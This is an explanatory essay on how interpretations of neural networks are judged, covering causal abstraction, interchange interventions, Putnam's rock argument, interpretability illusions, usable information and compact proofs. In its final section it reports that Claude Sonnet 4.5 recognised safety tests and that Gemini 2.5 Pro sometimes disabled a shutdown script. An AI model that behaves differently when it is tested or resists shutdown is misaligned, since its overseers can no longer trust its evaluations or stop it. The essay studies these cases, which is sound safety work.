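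The failure to find an alignment with neurons doesn't prove that none exists. The search covered only blocks of adjacent neurons and missed at least one better option: the nearest neuron alignment scored 0.73, while the search's result scored 0.60. The rotation's scores are also somewhat inflated, because they come from the data used to learn it and each is the best of three attempts.

The researchers also tested whether the coordinates for the first comparison held its result or the two objects themselves, which later layers could then compare. They looked for a second rotation, within those coordinates, that would isolate the identity of the first object. The rotation they found scored about 0.51, so the network seems to store the result of the comparison and not the objects.

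The same test gave a different result for the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each pair of sentences differed by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The proposed algorithm had one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00. But the coordinates for entailment could be split into representations of the individual words, with a score of up to 0.98. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so a variable labelled "entails" can pass every interchange test before the network has worked out the entailment.

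DAS can also find structure in untrained networks with random weights. In such networks, it could not raise IIA above chance when the hidden layer was small, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because there was far more random structure to search. A high IIA from a flexible search in a large network is therefore weaker evidence of a match than the same IIA from a simple search in a small one.

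### What a score of 90% means

If an algorithm has an IIA of 90%, we can expect it to predict the network's output correctly after about nine in ten further swaps, provided we draw the inputs and choose the swaps in the same way. Even this needs a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses a standard bound for a score based on *n* randomly chosen swaps. With 95% confidence, the true score is within

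√(ln 40 / 2n)

of the measured one. That is about 14 percentage points for 100 swaps and 4 points for 1,000. The bound assumes that the researcher fixed *n* in advance, and doesn't hold for someone who keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good.

The choice of swaps can affect the measured agreement far more than sampling error does. Asiaee simplified a handwritten-digit recognition network by reducing one hidden layer from 512 units to 256. The simplified network agreed with the original 98.4% of the time when each of the 256 units had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Since both figures describe the same simplification, an agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the swaps were chosen.

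A score also needs a baseline. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, describe a network that computes AND with

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂,

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1. It is right on all four inputs. The algorithm again has one variable for each input, which they match to h₁ and h₂. There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, which makes 32 tests, and the network disagrees with the algorithm on six. Its IIA is therefore 81.25%.

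The network outputs "true" in only two of the 32 tests, and in both of them the swap replaces a state with itself. A rule that always predicts "false" would therefore be right in 30 tests, or 93.75% of the time, despite being wrong about the ordinary input (1, 1). Geiger, Wu and colleagues write that a higher IIA gives us more "license to reason about the high-level causal model", but for this network, a rule with no structure predicts the effects of swaps better than the algorithm does. A single training step on one of the failed swaps raised the IIA to 100% without changing the network's output for any ordinary input.

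An average also doesn't show where the failures are. On a task with two equally common answers, an algorithm could score 90% by being correct on 80% of the swaps and no better than chance on the rest, or by failing occasionally on every kind of input. In the first case, a researcher who worked out which swaps were in the 80% could rely on the algorithm for those. *Causal Abstraction* notes that one earlier definition of approximate abstraction uses the largest error instead of the average, and by that standard the AND network fails completely.

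Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, looked for such a boundary in GPT-2 small, which they had fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They used DAS to test what each layer had computed so far. Up to layer 4, they could find each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In the layers between, they got intermediate scores for each hypothesis that the model had added a particular pair of numbers but not yet the third. They concluded that the model is in different stages of the calculation on different inputs. The average scores alone don't establish this, since a mixture of partial sums on every input could produce similar scores.

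They therefore built combined algorithms that use different intermediate steps for different inputs, and no intermediate step for inputs that none of the candidates explains. This makes explicit a trade-off between the IIA and how much the algorithm explains, because a researcher can raise the IIA by leaving more inputs unexplained. An algorithm with no intermediate steps is trivially faithful. In the same experiment, a hypothesis whose only intermediate variable was the sum of all three numbers scored 100% at every layer. It required only that the chosen coordinates carry enough information to determine the answer. We would learn more about how the model adds from a score of 90% for "add the first two numbers, then the third".

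## Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

If any alignment map is allowed, even computing √(x²) counts as an abstraction of a network that never squares its input. Philosophers ran into the same problem decades earlier when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

### Putnam's rock

A *finite automaton* is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument, which for a rock goes as follows:

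1. Choose an automaton and a period of time. Suppose the automaton alternates between the states A and B, and the period is 12:00 to 12:07. At one step a minute, the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.
2. Let s₁ be the set of exact physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. These sets don't overlap, because Putnam assumes that outside influences such as radiation stop the rock from ever being in exactly the same state twice.
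3. Say that the rock is in state *a* whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state *b* whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
4. Map *a* to A and *b* to B.

The rock now goes through *a, b, a, b, a, b, a*, just as the automaton requires. For a different automaton, we only need to group the seven sets differently. John Searle similarly argued in 1990 that, under the right interpretation, his wall implements the word processor WordStar.

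Putnam was attacking the theory that to have a mind is to implement the right computation, since on that theory the rock would have a mind too. But his argument also threatens ordinary explanations that appeal to algorithms. Curtis-Trudel's *Computation in Context* gives the example of a robot on an obstacle course. We should be able to predict the robot's path if we know which pathfinding algorithm it implements, but we can't if it implements all of them.

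### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping covers only what happened to the rock, so it matches the rock to one run of the automaton rather than to the automaton itself. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to go into *b* whenever it was in *a*, however it got there. If the weather had changed slightly at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that belongs to neither group. The rule also covers states that the automaton doesn't visit on a particular run. If it includes "C is followed by D", the rock needs a state that corresponds to C and would lead to one that corresponds to D, even if the run never reaches C.

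Chalmers shows that these objections are easier to meet than they seem. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which reliably goes through a long series of states, and a dial, which stays where it is set. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and each new dial setting gives another series of physical states that can be matched to the parts of the automaton the actual run missed. Any system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input.

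Matching a system to an arbitrary algorithm is only slightly harder when the algorithm takes inputs. Chalmers proves that a system with a dial and a complete record of its past inputs implements every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour. For example, a device that always outputs 0, if it has a dial and such a record, implements a program that tests whether each input is prime and outputs 0 either way. The record always contains enough information to determine which state the program would be in, so a mapping can match the device's states to the program's even though the device never tests for primes.

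To exclude such cases, Chalmers uses automata whose states have several parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the system must respond correctly to every combination of values, including combinations that never arise on their own. An interchange intervention creates such combinations, for example by combining the first comparison from one run of the pairs network with the second comparison from another.

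Recording past inputs in each region no longer helps, because the records stop making sense when someone recombines them. Chalmers found one remaining loophole, a system in which every part records the whole previous state of every other part. With three parts, the records triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length, which no physical system could sustain. Chalmers still thought such a system shouldn't count, and suggested requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but he left open how to define "uniform".

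### Choosing the description first

Curtis-Trudel answers Putnam differently, accepting that every system may implement every automaton but denying that this makes claims about implementation trivial. Curtis-Trudel compares implementation to counting, using an example from Frege. A pile of playing cards numbers 52 if we count cards and one if we count packs. This doesn't make counting trivial, because someone who asks "How many cards?" has already chosen what to count, and only one answer is right.

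Putnam's recipe likewise needs a new grouping of the rock's states for each automaton. Once we fix a scheme for labelling states, whether the system implements a given automaton under it is an empirical question. We can also have good reasons for choosing a particular scheme. Engineers design digital circuits to have two stable states, one near 0 volts and the other nowadays near 2 or 3 volts, so it makes sense to group a circuit's states around those voltages. Known anatomy narrows the choice of scheme for a brain.

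In work on neural networks, the alignment map serves as the labelling scheme. If we fix the map and which coordinates belong to each variable, a given swap has one effect on the output, so two algorithms that predict different effects can't both be right. However, distributed alignment search fits a new rotation to each algorithm it tests, much as Putnam's recipe makes a new grouping for each automaton. Curtis-Trudel's reply therefore helps only if researchers have some reason for using a map other than that it makes their algorithm fit.

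### A theorem about neural networks

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a modern counterpart of Putnam's claim in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Their alignment maps translate each layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates without losing information, and can otherwise be arbitrarily complex. They showed that if an algorithm and a network meet five conditions, then under some alignment map every interchange intervention on the network has the same effect as the matching intervention on the algorithm.

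| Condition | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another | Leaves unused activations for the map to exploit |
| Different inputs give different activations in every layer (*injectivity*) | Ensures that each layer has enough information to work out every variable |
| For every output, each layer has some activations that lead to it (*surjectivity*) | Ensures that the map can always reach the answer the algorithm requires |
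| The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer | Provides room for the variables and for a record of everything else |
| The network solves the task | Makes the two agree when nobody intervenes |

These conditions are fairly mild. The set of possible texts or digital images is countable. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights is almost certain to be injective. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. Surjectivity can fail in a language model, because some words may never be the most likely choice, whatever the internal state, but this is rare in practice.

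The small absolute-value network is enough to illustrate the proof. Let its inputs be whole numbers, and consider an algorithm that it clearly doesn't use:

1. Set E to the largest even number that is not above *x*.
2. Add 1 if *x* is odd, and return the absolute value of the result.

We start with the states that occur on ordinary inputs. We replace h₁ and h₂ with two coordinates, *c* and *d*, that both equal *x* on every ordinary run. The activations (0, 3) for the input −3 become (−3, −3), and those for 6 become (6, 6). Either coordinate identifies the input, so we can calculate E from *c* while *d* still stores *x*.

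Now suppose we copy *c* from the run on 6 into the run on −3. The coordinates become (6, −3), which no input produces, so we are still free to choose which activations they stand for. In the algorithm, E is now 6 and the input is odd, so the output should be 7. We therefore let (6, −3) stand for h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 4, which the network adds to output 7. We can do the same for every other pair of inputs, using different activations each time, because infinitely many pairs of numbers add up to any given total.

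The general proof goes through the layers in order and repeats these steps wherever the algorithm has a variable. Injectivity and countability let each coordinate encode the whole state. Surjectivity guarantees at least one set of activations that leads to the required output. Because a network's output changes smoothly with its activations, there are then uncountably many nearby sets to choose from, which is enough for the countably many combinations of coordinates that each need one.

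This construction meets Chalmers's requirement about what would have happened, because the network would output 7 if its hidden units were 3 and 4. But it doesn't meet the one for separate regions, since *c* and *d* each depend on both hidden units. Chalmers had warned that if an arbitrary mapping of the whole system is allowed to determine each part, the requirement that the parts be independent becomes ineffective.

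Geiger and colleagues, in their philosophical paper on implementation, nevertheless accept the result for the same reason as the roundabout pairs circuit, which is that the map lets someone control the network as the algorithm describes. They even suggest reading the proof as a recipe for control. But in the even-number example, someone had to run the algorithm to learn that (6, −3) should lead to 7. The map contains the algorithm's results, and the network only adds two numbers.

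### Matching networks that can't do the task

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity and measured their IIA on new data. The simplest map left the neurons as they were. The next was linear, like the rotations in distributed alignment search, and the most complex were reversible neural networks with up to ten layers.

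They first repeated the earlier experiments on the pairs task. With linear maps, the two algorithms that compare pairs fitted much worse in the third layer than in the first, as before. With non-linear maps, both fitted almost perfectly in every layer. Anyone who had concluded from the linear results that the comparisons were present only in the early layers would have to explain why they can be found in every layer with a more flexible map. The most complex map also reached an IIA of over 80% in small networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

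The third algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, stayed near 50% even with the non-linear map. Sutter and colleagues traced this to the map, not to missing information in the network. When they trained the map on 1,000 examples, it fitted more than 99% of them, but when they trained it on 1.28 million, it fitted no more than 55%. The map was probably too small to represent the function that the proof describes.

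The indirect object experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names in a sentence come in the order "A and B … A gave to B" or "A and B … B gave to A". Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet the non-linear map reached an IIA of 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they don't solve the task. A perfect score is still possible because every test includes a swap, through which the map can supply the answer.

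Training reduced how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to learn the task around step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training. One- and two-layer maps reached a perfect score only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, roughly in line with the model's own accuracy. So the simpler maps' scores partly reflect what the model has learned, while the eight-layer map's score reflects almost none of it.

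Geiger and colleagues point to how hard the maps were to find and write that even multi-layer reversible networks could not learn them. Those networks did fail to learn a map for the algorithm that stores the first object, but they could learn one for the indirect object task. The difficulty of finding a map therefore gives little protection against a false match.

### Restricting maps to linear ones

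Requiring linear maps rules out the even-number algorithm. In the run on 0, both hidden units are 0. Swapping in E from the run on 1 should leave the output at 0, because E is 0 for both inputs. Swapping in E from the run on 2 should raise the output to 2. Under any linear map, the second swap changes the hidden units twice as much as the first, so it must also change the output twice as much. If the first swap leaves the output at 0, the second must too, so no linear map can pass both tests.

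The restriction to linear maps is convenient, but it also suits how networks compute. Each layer begins by taking weighted sums, so the next layer can easily read a variable that lies along a direction in activation space. Geiger and colleagues argue that an algorithm is a good guide to new behaviour only if the states that carry it are native to the way the system works, and linear maps are one attempt to find such states.

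Networks don't have to encode everything linearly. Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's size. Language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A circle still lies in a plane, which a linear map can pick out. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map. Some neuroscientists find linear maps too permissive, while others find them too strict.

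A researcher who allows only linear maps also can't use the results as evidence that the network encodes things linearly. Sutter and colleagues found it suggestive that the linear maps' scores followed the Pythia model's accuracy so closely, but said they couldn't formalize this intuition. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too had learned some of the task.

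*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) limits maps in a different way. It assumes that a constructive abstraction is already correct and works out which changes of representation are guaranteed to preserve it. This could let researchers restrict maps based on theory instead of habit, but it can't be used to check whether the assumed abstraction is correct.

### Penalising complexity

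One could allow non-linear maps and penalize them for complexity, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't determine how large the penalty should be. If a linear map scores 90% and a four-layer map scores 100%, for example, the definition gives no way to decide which is better evidence. Researchers who train probes have argued over a similar trade-off for years, and Sutter and colleagues note that it remains unsettled.

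Comparing each map's score with the score of the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network removes the need to choose a penalty for complexity. In the largest Pythia model, this comparison rules out the eight-layer map and favours the linear one. It shows whether a score depends on training, but not whether a complicated map is wrong. A network could learn a complicated encoding, and a penalty would then count against the correct description for reasons unrelated to the network.

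Some philosophers would exclude maps like the one for even numbers because they group states in unnatural ways. Chalmers doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule out such maps. Geiger and colleagues add that any appeal to naturalness, or to what the states represent, needs a justification beyond control and prediction, since the complicated maps already provide control. Until someone provides one, the main reason to prefer simple maps is that people can use the accounts they give.

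### Requiring the match to hold on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues would restrict what counts as a good explanation, not what counts as implementation. We usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, as well as understand the behaviour we have already observed, and most tasks have no complete list of instances. An algorithm is a good explanation if it helps us predict what the system will do in these new cases. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task. One alteration changed the currency in a question about whether a price falls between two numbers.

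The Pythia experiments offer some support for this view. In the main experiment, the training and test data used the same names but had no sentences in common. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, even complex maps no longer fitted the randomly initialised model, so the earlier perfect match evidently depended on familiar names. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% and the linear map did reasonably well.

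Whether a map generalises depends on how new the inputs are. The map for the random model generalised to new sentences and failed only when the names were also new. Researchers have to decide which changes in the inputs the match should hold under, based on what they want to use the algorithm for. But once they have stated the range of inputs, the network determines whether the match holds there. Requiring a map to generalise is therefore more principled than penalising its complexity, which can rule out a map however well it predicts.

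### Dormant pathways

A match can be linear and hold on every new input, yet still be wrong about how the network works. Consider a network with three hidden units,

u = x, v = 0 and w = x,

and the output 2v + w, which always equals *x*. The unit *u* has no connection to the output. The unit *v* does, but it is dormant, because it is 0 on every input. Only *w* carries *x* to the output.

Suppose a rotation picks out the direction midway between *u* and *v*, and we swap the activations along it. For the input 1, the units are (1, 0, 1), and for the input 3 they are (3, 0, 3). The two runs differ by 2 in *u*, and the swap splits this difference equally between *u* and *v*, adding 1 to each. The run on 1 now has the units (2, 1, 1) and the output 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as if we had swapped in the value of *x*. This happens for every pair of inputs, so the direction gets an IIA of 100%, although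 the unit that carries *x* hasn't changed.

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called results of this kind "interpretability illusions" and argued that distributed alignment search and similar methods are prone to them. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including Atticus Geiger, who was also an author of the 2023 paper, replied in 2024. As Sutter and colleagues summarise the reply, the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the results, and whether they count as illusions depends on how one defines causality.

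In the example, the disagreement is partly about what the interpretation refers to. Changing this direction controls the output, but the network doesn't use the direction to carry *x* to the output, because on ordinary inputs *v* never changes and *u* has no effect. A further intervention can separate these two claims. Copying both *u* and *v* from the run on 3 makes the units (3, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. If the direction carried *x* to the output, this larger swap would have changed the output too, because it includes that direction.

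Here the dormant pathway misleads us only about where the network stores *x*. *Parasite Features* (November 2026) described a case in which the interpretation is wrong about the algorithm itself. A language model has to make a verb agree with its subject in number, and the subject's gender should not affect the verb's number. But a linear alignment map can use a neuron with no causal role in the model and combine unrelated directions so that changing the gender changes the verb.

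The three-unit network can reproduce this mistake. Let *u* be 1 for a feminine subject and 0 for a masculine one, let *w* be 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and let an output of 1 stand for a plural verb. The units are (0, 0, 0) for "the man" and (1, 0, 0) for "the woman". Swapping along the same direction as before changes the units for "the man" to (½, ½, 0), and the output rises from 0 to 1, so "the man is" becomes "the man are". Copying *u* and *v* together leaves the verb singular.

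## What makes an interpretation usable, and for which observer?

People can use an algorithm that matches a network only if they can follow the algorithm. A researcher who has a week to study a circuit of fifty components may learn a lot from it. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) considers a different observer, a general practitioner who uses an AI system to help with a diagnosis. This doctor has only a few minutes and may not know what an attention head is.

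Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts an interpreter already has and on what the interpreter wants to do. As with faithfulness, the full claim therefore has the form

*E* is usable by the observer *O* for the task *K*.

### Predicting what a network will do

An interpretation makes a network *simulatable* for someone if it lets that person predict the network's outputs on new inputs. Most people who know the term "absolute value" can predict that the small network will return 7 for −7 if they are told that it returns the absolute value of its input. Someone who doesn't know the term could predict this just as well if told that the network "drops the minus sign".

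A fair test of simulatability has to measure how well people predict the model's output without the explanation, because they can often guess it from common sense. It also has to account for explanations that give the answer away, such as "the model noticed that this review is negative".

In a 2020 experiment, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's outputs. In one test, participants studied the classifier's outputs with explanations, then predicted its outputs on new examples without explanations. In another, they saw an input with its output and explanation, then predicted the output for an altered version of the input. Only two of the five explanation methods clearly helped. LIME, which estimates how much each feature of an input contributed to the output, helped with data in tables. A method that compares inputs with typical examples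 helped with the altered inputs. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

People who can simulate a model may still be bad at noticing its mistakes. In experiments published in 2021 by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Every version of the model made the same predictions, but each used either two or eight features and either showed or hid its inner workings. Participants who saw the inner workings of a two-feature model could simulate it best, but they did not follow its advice more closely. Participants who saw a model's inner workings were also worse at correcting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

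### Information that an observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure that depends on what an observer can compute. Let V be the set of predictors that the observer can run, each of which gives probabilities for the possible values of Y. The observer pays a penalty of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the predictor gave to the value that turned out to be true. H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty the observer can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest after seeing it. The *usable information* in X about Y is the difference:

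I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, this equals Shannon information, the measure Harding used for her Information condition.

Suppose a general sends the order "attack" or "retreat", each half the time, as a two-digit code. Each order has two codes, and the general picks one at random.

| Message | Order |
|---|---|
| 00 | attack |
| 11 | attack |
| 01 | retreat |
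| 10 | retreat |

An enemy intercepts the message but, like a linear probe, can only take a weighted sum of the digits and convert it into a probability. Before seeing the message, the enemy can do no better than give each order a probability of ½, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit. The average sum for the two "attack" messages equals the average for the two "retreat" messages whatever the weights, so the enemy still does best by answering ½ every time, and the average penalty stays at 1 bit. The usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

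An ally who knows the key replaces each message with a single digit, 1 if its two digits match and 0 if they don't. If the enemy got this digit, they could predict the order almost with certainty using a weighted sum. H_V(Y | X) would fall to 0, and the usable information would be 1 bit.

By Shannon's measure, decoding achieved nothing. The original message determines the order, so it already carried 1 bit. The *data processing inequality* says that for any function *t*,

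I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

Shannon's measure obeys this rule because it assumes an observer who can compute everything, including *t*, and who therefore gains nothing when *t* is computed in advance. Usable information can break the rule because the enemy can't compare the digits and gains when someone else does. Xu and colleagues make the same point about RSA encryption. An encrypted message carries the same Shannon information as its plain text, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but any actual reader learns far more from the plain text.

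A network's weights and input already determine its output, so an interpretation can't add Shannon information about that output, but it can make the existing information easier for people to use. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes a similar point about features computed from data. How much an interpretation helps depends on the observer, and someone who can already work out what it describes from the weights and input gains nothing from it.

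Almudévar and Ortega (2026) show in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that comparisons between networks also depend on the observer. Two sets of activations can look different to an observer limited to simple maps but identical to one who can use more complex maps.

Text can also become more informative for machines without becoming more informative for people. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decide whether to select each product listed on the online marketplace Etsy, then measured how much the listing's text helped another language model predict the decision. Listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contained 0.645 bits of usable information out of a possible 1 bit, and later ones contained 0.143 bits more. They also asked people to make choices about listings and to estimate how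 likely another person who saw the listing would be to guess their choice. There was no clear change for people, with later listings containing 0.015 bits less (95% confidence interval for the change: −0.044 to 0.014). Because the human figure relies on people's own estimates rather than measured predictions, the directions of the two changes are easier to compare than their sizes.

Usable information measures only how well someone can predict. Anyone with a calculator can use √(x²) to predict the small network's output perfectly, so it gets a perfect score even though it is structurally unfaithful.

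### Interpretation as compression

Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. A table of a pendulum's positions could fill a book, but an equation and the starting position are enough to reproduce it. The equation is shorter because the motion follows a regular pattern, and it also predicts positions that are not in the table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. Zipping a document keeps all its Shannon information but leaves almost no usable information for a human reader.

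We can measure how much an interpretation compresses by using it in a proof. Suppose we want to guarantee that the small network returns the absolute value of every whole number from −1,000 to 1,000. We could run it 2,001 times. But if we use the interpretation that one unit handles positive numbers and the other handles negative ones, we only need to multiply the weights along each path, which gives 1 × 1 = 1 for positive inputs and −1 × 1 = −1 for negative ones. These two multiplications cover every case. The formula √(x²) doesn't shorten the proof, because nothing in the network corresponds to its steps.

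*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head, which copies what it attends to and gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The researchers wrote programs that use parts of this interpretation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy, assuming the worst about everything the interpretation leaves out. The length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

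| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Also group small numbers together | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The 34-million-step proof works because attention takes a weighted average of what it copies. If the model is right on simpler sequences such as (3, 3, 60, 25) and (17, 17, 60, 25), it must also be right on the mixture (3, 17, 60, 25).

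The refinement missing from the last row shows how knowledge of a mechanism can tighten a guarantee. Suppose one part of a model adds 0 to the right answer's score when a certain number is 1 and 10 when it is 2, and a second part does the reverse, so the total is always 10. If we assume the worst about each part separately, we can guarantee only a total of 0. But if we know that the second part depends mainly on that number, we can include its average contribution for each value of the number when we check the first part, and the guarantee rises to 10.

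Gross and colleagues also found that more faithful interpretations gave better guarantees at the same proof length. Some of their proofs assume that the attention a number gets depends only on its size. The guaranteed accuracy was higher in models where this assumption was closer to the truth.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, require the checking program to return a valid minimum accuracy whatever interpretation it receives, so a false interpretation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. They used this method to compare accounts of networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier teams had described different algorithms for the task, and neither description led to a useful guarantee. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. Their fuller account gave a proof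 that ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the models.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained an MLP that earlier researchers had described only by listing its outputs. The model adds two numbers *a* and *b* and returns the remainder after division by 59. Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates the integral

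∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π, *c* is a possible answer and *k* is one of a few frequencies. The right side is largest when *c* is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, so the known error of such approximations limits the MLP's error. Checking this takes time proportional to the number of weights, and doesn't require running the MLP on all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

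These proofs are hard to extend to larger models because small unexplained errors could add up. If ε is the largest possible error after one layer, and the next layer can multiply a difference by at most K, the error after that layer could be as large as

K · ε + δ,

where δ is the new error that the interpretation introduces there. With K = 3, an error of 0.01 could grow to about 590 over ten layers even if no layer added anything new. In practice errors often cancel out, but a proof can't assume that they will without a reason. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices separately, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless. A weak guarantee is therefore not good evidence that an interpretation is false.

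*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to build such proofs automatically. A *crosscoder* describes the activations of many layers with a single list of features, only a few of which are active on any input. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave useful guarantees for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. One reason is that several features often affect the same neuron, so their effects can't be calculated separately. On average, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of the features' total input to a neuron. Adding a penalty during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction accuracy.

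A compact proof makes an interpretation usable for a computer with limited time, but not necessarily for a person, who wouldn't read two million arithmetic operations. But in another paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi value the method because it tests accuracy and simplicity together, and a test of either alone is easy to pass.

### Could a network use concepts that nobody can grasp?

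Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept *alien* if a network uses it but no one could translate it into terms that people understand. According to their *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, such concepts don't matter much. The strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak form is that people can understand most of it. They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if at least the weak form is true, but they present the principle as a conjecture and give no argument for it.

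Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare minds to general-purpose computers, which can simulate one another given enough time and memory. They suggest that minds like ours might similarly be able to understand any other mind of the same class, with the help of good explanations, external memory and other tools. But a person with enough paper could simulate any network by doing its multiplications by hand, and would understand it no better than someone who had read its complete trace. The analogy therefore supports the principle only if understanding extends between minds as simulation does between computers. The principle also needs a definition of the complexity class that doesn't mention human understanding, or it would be true by definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave that definition to future work.

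Some concepts that seem alien may only be unfamiliar. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and showed examples of them to four leading grandmasters, who then did better on new positions that involved the same concepts. This is some reason to think that people can learn such concepts. But the researchers had kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI system, and they tested only grandmasters, so the result is weak evidence about other concepts or other people.

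A network could contain too much detail for a person to understand, even if every concept in it were easy. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Leo Gao of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues that the world is very detailed, that AI systems absorb much of this detail, and that no person can hold it all in mind. Looking up only the part relevant to one question doesn't fully solve the problem, because one must also show that nothing elsewhere in the network would change the answer. This objection matters most for people who want certainty, since someone who only needs to predict most outputs can leave more of the network unexplained.

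### Practical results or full understanding

Researchers disagree about whether to judge interpretations by what people can do with them now or by how fully they explain the network. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and the interpretability team at Google DeepMind explain why they stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now choose a measurable *proxy task*, on which success would be evidence of progress towards making advanced AI safe, and try the simplest methods first.

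Their main evidence is their own experience with *sparse autoencoders*, which break a layer's activations into a list of features. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the features reconstructed the activations, but could not tell how much the improvement mattered. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected probes built on these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but mostly the probes did not. They still found the features useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

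They also cite an audit of Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in safety tests had dropped to 0%, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers weakened this recognition by subtracting a direction from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need a full account of the model. In another case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. They made the instruction clearer, without needing to look at the model's activations, and the model then complied every time.

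Gao replies that researchers most need a full understanding when a model's behaviour fits several competing explanations, such as when it might be hiding its aims. He compares practical methods to changing a program's settings until it works. Without knowing why the fix worked, nobody can tell when it will fail, which matters because future AI systems may differ greatly from current ones.

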